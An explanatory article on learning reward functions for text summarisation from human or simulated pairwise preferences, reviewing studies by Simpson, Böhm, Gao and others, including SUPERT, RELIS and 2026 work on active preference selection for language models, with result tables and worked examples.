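For the first experiment, Simpson and colleagues took 2,808 questions about Apple products, cooking and travel from the website StackExchange. Each question had 100 candidate answers, including the one the asker had accepted. A neural network called COALA supplied the prior mean. The simulated user preferred answers that overlapped more with the accepted answer, as measured by ROUGE-L, but made mistakes in 17% of comparisons.

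The table shows how often the accepted answer ranked first after ten comparisons.

| Model and strategy | Apple | Cooking | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA, no comparisons | 31.8% | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, random | 27.2% | 36.8% | 41.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, APRIL's uncertainty sampling | 23.3% | 30.8% | 34.7% |
| Gaussian process, random | 35.2% | 48.9% | 55.6% |
| Gaussian process, pair uncertainty | 29.0% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
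| Gaussian process, information gain | 30.2% | 37.2% | 46.9% |
| Gaussian process, Thompson sampling | 27.4% | 35.3% | 41.4% |
| Gaussian process, expected improvement | 61.5% | 75.0% | 78.4% |

Expected improvement averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 47% for random questions with the same model and prior. Most of the other strategies did worse than asking no questions. Simpson and colleagues explain that the uncertainty-based strategies start by comparing poor answers whose utilities are uncertain. The winner of such a comparison gains utility and can then rank above better answers that the user has not yet seen. With a different scorer, built on BERT, ten questions chosen by information gain cut the accuracy on cooking from 50% to 14%, while expected improvement raised it to 72%.

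This success depended on the prior mean. When Simpson and colleagues instead averaged COALA's scores with the learned ones at the end, expected improvement reached only 46.9% on cooking. Pair uncertainty, though, did better with averaging (45.1%) than with the prior (39.2%).

The task was also easier than real use would be. The accepted answer overlaps perfectly with itself, so the simulated user rates it far above nearly all of the other 99. A real user who doesn't already know the answer may not recognise it as easily.

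### Rating summaries

For each DUC cluster, Simpson and colleagues generated 10,000 summaries from random sentences and described each by 205 features, mostly the presence of common word pairs. The simulated user followed the ROUGE-based utility and was right in 66% of comparisons, which they write matches the accuracy of the people in Gao and colleagues' study. But this simulated user makes fewer mistakes than those people on any given pair, because its noise constant was 1 on the 0–10 scale and the constant fitted to them was 2.14. The overall accuracies can still match because accuracy also depends on which pairs the user sees.

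The researchers tried both Ryang and Abekawa's hand-made formula and SUPERT as priors. SUPERT, a scorer from 2020, extracts a makeshift reference from the source documents and compares the summary with it, using encodings from a version of BERT. The next table gives results after 20 answers, averaged over the three DUC datasets. "Top 100" is NDCG, a measure that rates the 100 highest-ranked summaries by their utility, gives more weight to higher ranks, and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

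| Model and strategy | Top 100, hand-made formula | Pearson correlation over the whole pool, hand-made formula | Top 100, SUPERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.570 | 0.287 | 0.628 |
| Bradley–Terry, random | 0.627 | 0.367 | 0.657 |
| Bradley–Terry, APRIL's uncertainty sampling | 0.641 | 0.373 | 0.566 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.584 | 0.268 | 0.629 |
| Gaussian process, information gain | 0.658 | 0.371 | 0.655 |
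| Gaussian process, Thompson sampling | 0.661 | 0.411 | 0.672 |
| Gaussian process, expected improvement | 0.683 | 0.337 | 0.689 |

Expected improvement found the best top 100 with either prior, although four of the other strategies in the table ranked the whole pool more accurately with the hand-made formula as the prior. With random questions, the Gaussian process did worse than the Bradley–Terry model, so the advantage comes from the choice of questions.

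### The learned ranking as a reward

A reward that is accurate only for the best summaries could still mislead a reinforcement learner. To check this, Simpson and colleagues gave a learner the true utilities on DUC 2001, then replaced the rewards of the worst summaries with a single low value. The ROUGE scores of the learner's summaries rose as more rewards were replaced, until about 90% of the candidates had the same reward. However, the best candidates always kept their correct rewards, so the test does not show what happens when a learned reward overrates a bad summary.

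They then used the learned rankings as rewards, with SUPERT as the prior and 5,000 rounds of training per cluster. These are the ROUGE-1 scores of the finished summaries:

| Answers | Strategy | DUC 2001 | DUC 2002 | DUC 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SUPERT alone | 0.324 | 0.345 | 0.375 |
| 20 | Bradley–Terry, APRIL's uncertainty sampling | 0.335 | 0.364 | 0.390 |
| 20 | Gaussian process, random | 0.324 | 0.358 | 0.383 |
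| 20 | Gaussian process, information gain | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.394 |
| 20 | Gaussian process, expected improvement | 0.355 | 0.385 | 0.419 |
| 100 | Bradley–Terry, APRIL's uncertainty sampling | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.377 |
| 100 | Gaussian process, random | 0.317 | 0.344 | 0.372 |
| 100 | Gaussian process, information gain | 0.331 | 0.367 | 0.394 |
| 100 | Gaussian process, expected improvement | 0.370 | 0.406 | 0.422 |

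With 20 answers, expected improvement gained two to three times as much over SUPERT as APRIL's strategy did, and it also did better with 100 answers. The runs with 100 answers used SUPERT's encodings instead of the 205 features, so the number of answers isn't the only difference between the two halves of the table. Repeated runs of the reinforcement learner varied by less than 0.004, but the reward stayed fixed across them, so this figure doesn't include variation in the user's answers.

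None of these experiments involved real users. As in the APRIL simulations, ROUGE both determined the preferences and scored the finished summaries. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that people may make systematic errors rather than random ones, and they call for tests with real users.

### Costs and limits

Computation is not a serious obstacle. Approximate inference made it possible to update the model after an answer in about a second on an ordinary four-core desktop computer.

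The text representation matters more. SUPERT's encodings have 1,024 numbers per summary, too many to learn from 20 answers, and using them instead of the simpler features lowered the top-100 score with expected improvement from 0.689 to 0.636. Simpson and colleagues write that the encodings are superior after 100 answers, but their results support this only for DUC 2001 (0.728 against 0.668). The simpler features still led on DUC 2002 (0.788 against 0.752) and DUC 2004 (0.815 against 0.769).

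The model also treats all of the scorer's predictions as equally reliable, even if some are much less so. The user compares only summaries from a fixed pool, so these comparisons can't identify a good summary outside it. The reinforcement learner can build such a summary, but the reward for it is extrapolated from the features of summaries in the pool.

Fang, Gor and Simpson, in *Efficiently Acquiring Human Feedback with Bayesian Deep Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that adjusts its text encoding to the user's preferences. They estimated its uncertainty by running it 20 times with random parts switched off. After four simulated answers per question, expected improvement with this network picked the accepted StackExchange answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the Gaussian process.

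On summaries, the network scored 0.660 after six answers, which Fang and colleagues compare with 0.636 for the Gaussian process after 20. But 0.636 is the average with SUPERT's encodings, and the Gaussian process had reached 0.689 with the simpler features. The network clearly needs fewer answers to get a reasonable result, but these figures do not show that its final ranking is better.

The same search can also save computing time when an automatic quality model, rather than a user, scores the candidates. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (Cheng, 2024) applied it to lists of candidate translations. It reached the same measured quality after scoring 70 candidates as a baseline did after scoring 180.

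### Informed and random questions for language models

Developers of language models must choose which pairs of replies to send to annotators. In 2024, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* reported that earlier Bayesian attempts to select informative pairs had performed worse than expected. Results from 2026 are mixed.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, claims the largest saving. In its system, a language model with nine billion parameters writes 16 replies to each prompt. A reward model with 100 small output networks then makes 100 predictions about each pair of replies, and the algorithm requests feedback on the pair for which the predictions vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment",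 and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 answers, this system matched a standard method trained on 200,000. The choice of questions explains only part of this tenfold reduction. The standard method collects all its answers about replies from the original model, while the new one updates the model after every 64 answers and includes a change that stops training from collapsing. A fairer comparison is with a version that learns in much the same way but uses two randomly chosen replies for each question. Asghari and colleagues report a gain over that version too, but the tenfold figure does not measure it. Their projected thousandfold reduction is an extrapolation to a million answers. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided all the answers and was also used to judge the final results.

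*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The researchers trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to preferences without a separate reward model. Their active strategy selected the prompts with the most varied replies, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in the model's own implied scores. Automatic judges supplied the preferences. The active strategy did not consistently win more comparisons than random selection, and each cycle of questions and updates took about 20 times as long.

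The one clear exception was the weakest model, Gemma-2B, when trained to avoid harmful replies. With random pairs, some training runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points, depending on the judge. Accuracy hardly changed with the active strategy. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because a modern language model's replies are already varied and relevant. That would also explain much of the contrast with Simpson and colleagues, whose pools of randomly chosen sentences contained mostly poor summaries. But the negative result applies to only one strategy. Varied replies do not show that the system's predictions of what people prefer are uncertain, and a large difference in implied scores means that it already predicts a clear winner. Asghari and colleagues instead looked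 for pairs where their estimates disagreed, which is closer to the information-gain strategy.

Pairs with a clear winner may still be useful for training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes two strategies that favour pairs with large predicted gaps in quality, and reports equal or better results than static baselines with as little as a sixth of the annotations. The saving relative to random selection may differ. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) questions the standard selection criteria, which come from classical experimental design and ignore the structure of preference data. Its algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preferences.

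Whether informed questions are worth the extra computation also depends on who answers them. Oh and colleagues used an automatic judge, which makes it easy to ask more random questions instead, so a twentyfold slowdown is hard to justify. But a much slower selection method could still be worthwhile if it saves a few questions for a person who needs 43 seconds to compare two short summaries, or several minutes for two long replies.

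## Agreement with human judgement, compared with ROUGE

The experiments with simulated users cannot show whether people agree with ROUGE, because ROUGE determined those users' preferences. Böhm and colleagues used 2,500 human-rated CNN/DailyMail summaries to test how well 12 reference-based metrics and their own learned reward agree with human judgement.

They tested the reward with five-fold cross-validation. In each round, they trained the network on 64% of the data, validated it on 16% and tested it on the remaining 20%. The test portion changed every round and never included summaries whose ratings had been used for training or validation in that round.

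### Correlation with the ratings

The next table gives the main summary-level correlations. The two cosine metrics use the pre-trained encoders InferSent and BERT to turn the summary and the reference into vectors, then measure how similar the vectors are.

| Score | Needs a reference | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.290 | 0.304 |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.259 | 0.278 |
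| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.274 | 0.297 |
| BLEU-3 | Yes | 0.317 | 0.312 |
| BERT cosine | Yes | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| InferSent cosine | Yes | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| Peyrard and Gurevych's feature-based method | No | 0.177 | 0.189 |
| Learned reward, regression loss | No | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| Learned reward, pairwise loss | No | 0.505 | 0.531 |

The learned reward agreed with the ratings much better than any metric that could consult a reference. But a correlation of 0.5 still leaves many summaries in the wrong order. Take an invented article with five summaries:

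| Summary | Average human rating | Rank by rating | Rank by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0.0 | 4 | 3 |
| E | −0.6 | 5 | 5 |

If there are n summaries and no ties, Spearman's rho is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a summary's two ranks. The squared differences here are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, so rho is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The reward orders seven of the ten pairs correctly, but it puts C above both A and B, and D above B. Its favourite is only the third-best summary.

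If the scores and ratings roughly follow bell curves, the learned reward ranks about 70% of summary pairs in the same order as the human ratings, compared with about 60% for ROUGE-1 and 50% for guessing. Noise in the ratings explains only a small part of the remaining disagreement, since a perfect reward could still have reached a Pearson correlation of about 0.9.

### Finding the good summaries

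Böhm and colleagues also tested whether each score could pick out the summaries people liked best. They call a summary good if its average human rating is at least 0.5 and it is one of the two highest-rated summaries of its article. Precision is the share of a score's picks that are good, and recall is the share of good summaries that the score picks.

In the example above, A and B are good and the reward's top two are C and A, so precision and recall are both 0.5. If B's rating were below 0.5, A would be the only good summary, and recall would rise to 1.

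| Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| InferSent cosine | 0.417 | 0.460 |
| BERT cosine | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| Feature-based method, regression loss | 0.271 | 0.306 |
| Learned reward, regression loss | 0.544 | 0.597 |
| Learned reward, pairwise loss | 0.556 | 0.608 |

Comparing the metrics with chance is more useful than the point Böhm and colleagues emphasise, that all the reference-based metrics stay below 0.5. They do not report the chance level, but we can estimate it from their figures. Precision divided by recall equals the number of good summaries divided by the number of picks. This ratio is between 0.90 and 0.93 for all 12 reference-based metrics and all the neural rewards, so the number of picks seems to be the same for each, presumably the two top-scoring summaries per article.

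That would mean 1,000 picks and about 915 good summaries among the 2,500. Choosing two of the five summaries at random would then give a precision of about 0.37 and a recall of 0.40. On this estimate, ROUGE-1 is hardly better than chance at finding good summaries, the BERT cosine is 7 percentage points better in precision, and the learned reward is 19 points better. The feature-based method would be worse than chance.

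ROUGE-1 has a correlation of 0.29 but still does badly here, possibly because it mainly identifies bad summaries. Chaganty and colleagues found this pattern in the question-answering data they collected alongside the summary ratings. ROUGE-L gave low scores to bad answers, but also to many good ones. Of the 304 answers that scored above 0.5, 94% were correct, but so were 71% of the 1,151 that scored lower.

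This weakness matters more for a reward than for an evaluation metric, because a reward mainly has to separate the best summaries from the rest. The good-summary test therefore fits Böhm and colleagues' purpose better than the correlations do. They left building a general evaluation metric for future work.

### What the encoder and the loss contributed

These are the Spearman correlations for all the network designs:

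| Design | Encoder | Regression loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | CNN-RNN | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Main design | PMeans-RNN | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| Main design | BERT | 0.487 | 0.505 |
| SimRed | CNN | 0.340 | 0.396 |
| SimRed | PMeans | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| SimRed | BERT | 0.266 | 0.325 |

The encoder made the largest difference. In the main design with the pairwise loss, BERT raised the correlation from 0.354 to 0.505. The other two encoders did about as well as the best reference-based metrics, even though they used no reference summaries.

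The best result needed both a pre-trained encoder and human ratings to train the network on top of it. The BERT cosine alone reached only 0.312, even though it compared each summary with a reference.

The pairwise loss gave a higher Spearman correlation than the regression loss for every encoder, by between 0.007 and 0.059. For the model that Böhm and colleagues chose as their reward, the difference was 0.018, which was not significant (p = 0.468, from their supplement). The differences in Pearson correlation, precision and recall were not significant either. With BERT in the main design, the regression loss might have worked just as well.

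### Open questions about the test

Böhm and colleagues give the proportions of the data split but do not say whether they kept all five summaries of an article together. If they did not, the network could have been trained on some summaries of an article and tested on the others. They probably kept them together, because the good-summary test needs scores for all five summaries of an article, whereas a random fifth of the 2,500 summaries would contain only about one per article.

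They also do not state whether they calculated a correlation for each article and averaged the results, or pooled all the summaries. A pooled correlation would also rise if a metric gave higher scores to articles with better summaries, which does not help in choosing between two summaries of one article. The p-values suggest that they calculated a separate correlation for each article, at least for Spearman's rho. The p-value for the learned reward's lead over ROUGE-1 is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, which a t-test on 500 articles could produce but one on five folds hardly could.

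The p-values for Pearson's r are harder to understand. The learned reward's lead of 0.227 over ROUGE-1 has a p-value of 0.201, while its smaller lead of 0.157 over SimRed with power means has a p-value of 0.00017. Böhm and colleagues may have calculated the correlations and the p-values in different ways. The main paper claims a significant lead over all the reference-based metrics. According to the supplement, the lead is significant for Spearman's rho, precision and recall, but for Pearson's r the lead over ROUGE-1, BLEU-1 and both cosine metrics is not.

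Another problem is that the reference is one of the five rated summaries. It would get a perfect ROUGE score when compared with itself and rank first for every article, so the result for ROUGE would depend partly on how much the crowd workers liked the references. Böhm and colleagues seem to have avoided this, because the highest mark on the ROUGE-1 axis in the supplement's plots is 0.8. But if they left the references out for ROUGE and kept them in for the learned reward, they tested the two on slightly different sets of summaries, and the estimate of chance performance above would not apply to ROUGE.

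### Familiar systems and language quality

Cross-validation by article shows that the reward works on new articles, but not that it works on new summarisers. The same four systems, plus the reference writers, produced the summaries in both the training and the test data. If one system often repeats itself, the network can learn to recognise its style and give all its summaries low scores. It would then rank a new article's summaries fairly well without measuring how well each fits the article.

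Chaganty and colleagues warn that, in their experience, learned metrics perform poorly on systems they were not trained on. A stronger test would have been to train the reward on summaries from all but one system, then check how well it ranked the held-out system's summaries.

The training data also contained few bad summaries. For the summaries that humans rated lowest, the learned rewards were spread almost evenly over their range instead of concentrated at the bottom. Böhm and colleagues attribute this to the fairly high quality of the summarisation systems, and conclude that a training set needs a wide variety of summaries. Poor scoring of bad summaries is a weakness even in a function meant only as a reward, because a reinforcement learner will try many bad summaries early in training.

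The most important objection is that the ratings mostly measured language quality. According to Chaganty and colleagues, workers did not see the article, so they could not check whether a summary covered the main points or got the facts right. ROUGE measures content overlap with a reference summary, so it was unlikely to match these ratings closely.

In one example from their data, the reference summary of an article about an earthquake in Nepal reported the death toll, named a survivor and mentioned a helicopter rescue. One system's summary described a 15-year-old whom rescuers had pulled from the rubble, and said he was wearing a New York shirt and a blue neck brace. Workers changed almost nothing in it, but its vector similarity to the reference was only 0.27. Whether that low score is a mistake depends on whether a summary of this article should include the death toll.

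Across all 2,000 system summaries, similarity to the reference was weakly related to language quality. Among the 1,438 summaries with a similarity above 0.5, 75% needed little editing, compared with 52% of the other 562.

The comparison by Böhm and colleagues is good evidence that ROUGE poorly predicts how well written readers find a summary, and that a network trained on a few thousand ratings can predict this far more accurately. It is weaker evidence that the learned reward can judge content.

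### SUPERT: a reference made from the source

*SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) tested how well the learned reward measures content. The paper compared various scores, including the learned reward, with the Pyramid scores of more than 50 machine-generated summaries for each of the 92 topics in the TAC 2008 and 2009 data. Each topic has ten news articles. The learned reward did no better than guessing, with a Spearman correlation of −0.001 on TAC 2008 and 0.043 on TAC 2009.

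Gao and colleagues attribute this to the reward having been designed for summaries of single documents. That is probably part of the reason, since ten articles are a much longer input than one. But Pyramid scores measure only which facts a summary contains, while the reward had learned mostly about language from the crowd ratings. This mismatch could also explain the result, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

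SUPERT itself needs neither human ratings nor human-written references. It scores a summary in two steps:

1. Take the first ten or 15 sentences of each source document and use them together as a pseudo-reference.
2. Encode the words of the summary and the pseudo-reference with SBERT, a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, and measure how closely the two sets of words match.

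The pseudo-reference contains the first ten sentences from each of ten articles, about 2,500 words in total, while the summaries have at most 100 words. It works because news writers put the main facts first.

The second step uses the word mover's distance, the smallest total cost of matching the words of one text with those of the other:

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,d_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=b_j$$

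Here d is the distance between the vectors of summary word i and pseudo-reference word j, and T is the amount of word i matched with word j. The a's and b's are the word weights, which add up to 1 in each text. One word can be matched partly with several others.

Suppose the summary is "shut bridge" and the pseudo-reference is "closed bridge", with a weight of one half for each word. The distance between "shut" and "closed" is 0.2, the distance between the two uses of "bridge" is 0.1, and the other distances are 0.9. The smallest total distance is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. ROUGE would not count "shut" as a match, but here it adds 0.1 to the total, only 0.05 more than the repeated word "bridge".

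The next table shows how much each choice contributed. The figures are Spearman correlations with Pyramid scores at the summary level.

| Score | TAC 2008 | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the source, BERT | 0.066 | 0.099 |
| Cosine with the source, SBERT | 0.269 | 0.319 |
| Cosine with the source, TF-IDF | 0.330 | 0.395 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the source | 0.333 | 0.386 |
| Word matching with the whole source, SBERT | 0.428 | 0.435 |
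| Word matching with the first 10 sentences, SBERT | 0.455 | 0.450 |
| Word matching with the first 15 sentences, SBERT | 0.450 | 0.459 |
| ROUGE-1, four human references | 0.632 | 0.692 |

Matching individual words brought the largest improvement over comparing whole texts. Ordinary BERT vectors were almost useless for measuring similarity this way, which may also explain why SimRed did so badly with BERT. SimRed relies on cosine similarities between sentence vectors, and its one extra layer had only a small set of ratings to learn a better measure from.

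The position of the sentences mattered too. With ten random sentences from each document, the correlations fell to 0.228 and 0.279. Gao and colleagues also tried choosing sentences by their similarity to the rest of the source, but none of these methods clearly beat taking the opening sentences. SUPERT therefore depends on the conventions of news writing. Gao and colleagues suggest that comparing the summary with the whole source may work better when position is uninformative.

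The SUPERT paper reports that its metric's correlation with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 18–39% higher than that of the best earlier metrics that needed no human input. Tau is the share of summary pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly. On TAC 2008, it rose from 0.238 to 0.332. Ignoring ties, this means SUPERT ordered 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% for the best earlier metric and 75% for ROUGE-1. On TAC 2009, the improvement was smaller, from 0.288 to 0.340.

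ROUGE led on TAC but did poorly on CNN/DailyMail. On TAC it had four references per topic instead of one, and the human scores also suited it better because Pyramid scores depend on references too. The TAC test probably overstates how well ROUGE would match readers' opinions, and the CNN/DailyMail test understates how well it measures content.

Gao and colleagues then used SUPERT as the reward for a neural reinforcement learner that builds a summary for each topic. They compared it with two other rewards that need no references:

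| Reward | ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-2, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-1, TAC 2009 | ROUGE-2, TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula by Rioux and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.087 | 0.360 | 0.090 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.353 | 0.090 | 0.368 | 0.095 |
| SUPERT | 0.376 | 0.102 | 0.380 | 0.103 |

SUPERT produced the highest-scoring summaries on these measures, and its advantage over the other two rewards was statistically significant. However, nobody rated the summaries, so the experiment shows only that they overlapped more with human references. SUPERT also measures only content. A reward that combined it with one learned from the crowd ratings might cover both content and language, but neither group tested one.

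### Later benchmarks and language-model judges

SummEval, a later collection of human ratings, avoids several of the problems with the crowd ratings. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *UMSE*, describe its design. It covers 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with summaries from 16 neural systems, four times as many systems as in the earlier data. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary separately for four qualities:

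- coherence
- consistency with the facts in the article
- fluency
- relevance

Separate ratings show whether a metric recognises important content or only good writing, which one overall score can hide.

UMSE is a scorer trained without human ratings. For each article, its training data include the article's own reference as a good summary and, as a bad one, the same reference with one sentence replaced by a sentence from a similar article's reference. The bad summary still reads well and discusses a related subject, so the model can only recognise it by comparing it with the source. The crowd ratings may not have taught Böhm and colleagues' reward to make this comparison.

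UMSE still needs human-written references for training, but can score new summaries without them. The UMSE paper reports that it clearly beat strong reference-free metrics on SummEval. Human ratings may still be needed, because a swapped sentence is only one kind of fault and readers may care about others.

*DocAsRef* (2022) simplifies SUPERT's approach by dropping the pseudo-reference and giving an existing reference-based metric the source document in place of the reference. A later version of the paper also cites three studies from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged summaries and outperformed both reference-based and reference-free metrics. Unlike Böhm and colleagues' reward, these general-purpose language models had not been trained on a set of rated summaries. The paper objects that they need a lot of computing power and that other researchers may be unable to reproduce the scores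 because the models are closed.

A reward trained on human preferences can agree with people more often than a language-model judge does. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) compared the two on creative writing, using 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories for training and another 2,480 for testing. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human preference in 73% of pairs. Reward models trained on the story pairs, including one based on the Bradley–Terry model, did better. Stories are harder to judge than news summaries, because there is no source text to check them against and the judgement depends on taste. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so newer judges may have narrowed the gap.

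## Training summarisers on the learned reward

A reward function can only score summaries, so Böhm and colleagues used theirs to train two existing summarisers, NeuralTD and ExtAbsRL. NeuralTD copies sentences from the article and is trained separately on each article. It is based on Ryang and Abekawa's program and, like it, uses temporal-difference learning. ExtAbsRL learns one policy from many articles and rewrites the sentences it selects.

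### A value for every draft

The program gets a score only when it stops adding sentences, but it has to choose every sentence before then. Ryang and Abekawa therefore gave each draft d a value V(d), which estimates the score that the finished summary will get if the program continues from that draft. The program chooses the next sentence s with probability

$$P(s\mid d)=\frac{e^{V(d+s)/\tau}}{\sum_{s'}e^{V(d+s')/\tau}}$$

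where d + s is the draft with the new sentence added and τ is the temperature. This rule is known as softmax. Suppose three sentences would lead to drafts with values of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the program picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At 0.5, it picks the first 87% of the time. Ryang and Abekawa started at 1 and multiplied the temperature by 0.987 after each round, so it halved about every 53 rounds and was down to 0.02 by the last of the 300.

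The program learns by comparing each draft's value with what happens next. The difference, called the temporal-difference error, is

$$\delta = r + V(d') - V(d)$$

where d′ is the next draft and r is the reward for the step, which is zero until the program stops. After stopping, there is no next draft, so only the reward and V(d) remain.

Suppose the program starts with sentence A, adds sentence B, stops and receives a score of 3. Before this round, A had a value of 1 and AB had a value of 2. The error for A is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the error for AB is 3 − 2 = 1. In the simplest version of the method, the program moves A's value a small step towards 2 and AB's value a small step towards 3. The final score affects A only in later rounds, through the higher value of AB. Ryang and Abekawa used a setting that passes each error back in full to all earlier drafts. A then receives both errors, so its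 value moves directly towards the final score of 3.

The value function is a weighted sum of the draft's features, so correcting the value of one draft also changes the values of similar drafts. This is how the program learns about the millions of drafts it never builds.

### The neural version

In a weighted sum, an important word contributes the same amount whatever else the draft contains. For the 2019 version of APRIL, Gao and colleagues replaced the sum with a small neural network, which can learn how features interact. It takes 200 numbers describing the draft, passes them through two hidden layers of 100 units each, and outputs the value.

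They also adopted two techniques from DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games:

- **Replay.** The program does not build a new summary in every round. It draws a finished one from the pool of 5,000 random candidates, favouring those with high values, and splits it into the drafts that lead up to it.
- **Periodic updates.** The target for each draft is the value of the next draft, and at the end it is the reward. The program takes the target values from an older copy of the network and replaces that copy every 50 rounds. Otherwise, each correction would also shift the targets.

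Gao and colleagues tested the search separately from the reward by giving three learners the simulated user's true, ROUGE-based utility as the reward. LSTD in the table is a variant of the linear method, with weights fitted by least squares. All figures are for ROUGE-1.

| Learner | DUC 2001 | DUC 2002 | DUC 2004 | Time per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.442 | 0.475 | 0.473 | 30 seconds |
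| LSTD | 0.432 | 0.462 | 0.457 | 5 minutes |
| Neural | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.492 | 2 minutes |

Without replay, the neural learner took about ten minutes.

The network improved ROUGE-1 by 0.008 to 0.019 over the linear method. With a reward learned from only ten simulated answers, the two did about equally well, which Gao and colleagues attribute to noise in the reward. Even after 100 answers, the imperfect reward lowered APRIL's ROUGE scores far more than the choice of learner did.

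### RELIS: one reward for all documents, one policy for each

APRIL learns a new reward for each user and cluster. Gao and colleagues proposed RELIS (Reward Learning for Input-Specific Reinforcement Learning) to learn the reward only once. In the training phase, RELIS fits a reward function to summaries of many clusters. It then uses this function to train a separate policy for each new cluster, without needing a reference summary for that cluster.

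In the experiments, RELIS learned its reward from ROUGE scores rather than human ratings. The target was ROUGE-1 recall plus twice ROUGE-2 recall, averaged over the human-written reference summaries of the training clusters. Doubling ROUGE-2 balances the two scores, because its highest possible value is usually about half that of ROUGE-1.

Gao and colleagues generated 3,000 random summaries for each training cluster and drew 100,000 pairs from them. They fitted a weighted sum of features with the Bradley–Terry loss. The features included the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the source, the formula by Rioux and colleagues, TF-IDF weights, redundancy, and the share of the source's names that appear in the summary. Three other loss functions, including ordinary regression, worked about as well.

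Adding features from convolutional networks made the reward worse. These networks processed the summary without its source, so they could not measure how well the two matched.

The method could also use human preferences, but collecting 100,000 comparisons at 43 seconds each would take about 1,200 hours. Gao and colleagues found that cutting the number to 10,000 made the learned reward significantly worse. Fewer pairs might be enough if they were chosen carefully, but the RELIS experiments do not test this.

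### A bound on the loss

Gao and colleagues prove that the errors of the two stages add up in a simple way. Let N be the number of possible summaries of a cluster. The true rank of a summary is the number of summaries that it equals or beats, so the best one has rank N. The learned reward produces its own ranking. The theorem uses two error terms:

- ε is the largest difference between any summary's learned rank and its true rank.
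- δ is the search error. However long the policy trains, the average learned rank of its summaries may stay up to δ below N.

In the limit of unlimited training, the policy π then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\text{true rank of }y\big]\;\ge\; N-\delta-\epsilon$$

The loss is at most the ranking error ε plus the search error δ. By the definition of δ, the average learned rank of the policy's summaries is at least N − δ. Each summary's true rank is at most ε below its learned rank, so the average true rank is at least N − δ − ε.

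For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible summaries, the learned ranking misplaces none of them by more than 50 places, and the search reaches an average learned rank of 980. The average true rank is then at least 930.

The theorem holds for any source of rankings, including people. In these experiments, however, the true ranking is by ROUGE score, so a policy can be close to the theorem's optimum and still produce summaries that readers dislike. The bound also depends on the single worst misplacement, which may be large even if the two rankings correlate well.

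### How well RELIS worked

Gao and colleagues trained RELIS on two of the three DUC datasets and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each dataset served once as the test set. They first compared the learned ranking with the ranking by ROUGE. The last column gives NDCG for the top 1% of summaries, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Reward | Spearman's rho, DUC 2001 | Spearman's rho, DUC 2002 | Spearman's rho, DUC 2004 | Top 1%, DUC 2004 |
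|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula by Rioux and colleagues | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.372 | 0.701 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.549 | 0.525 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| RELIS | 0.601 | 0.560 | 0.617 | 0.802 |

The learned reward was much better than the hand-made formula, but most of that improvement required no learning, because the plain divergence, which is also one of RELIS's features, did almost as well.

Gao and colleagues compared the finished summaries from RELIS with those from several other systems. SRSum is a neural network that learns from reference summaries how sentences relate to each other. TCSum first learns to classify 1.8 million New York Times articles by subject, then uses what it has learned to select sentences. DeepTD is the cross-input reinforcement learner from the same paper. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 on a scale of 0 to 100.

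| System | DUC 2001 | DUC 2002 | DUC 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELIS | 34.73 / 8.66 | 37.11 / 9.12 | 39.34 / 10.73 |
| SRSum | 36.04 / 8.44 | 38.93 / 10.29 | 39.29 / 10.70 |
| TCSum | 36.45 / 7.66 | 36.90 / 8.61 | 38.27 / 9.66 |
| TCSum without the extra articles | 33.45 / 6.07 | 34.02 / 7.39 | 35.66 / 8.66 |
| DeepTD | 28.74 / 5.95 | 31.63 / 7.09 | 33.57 / 7.96 |
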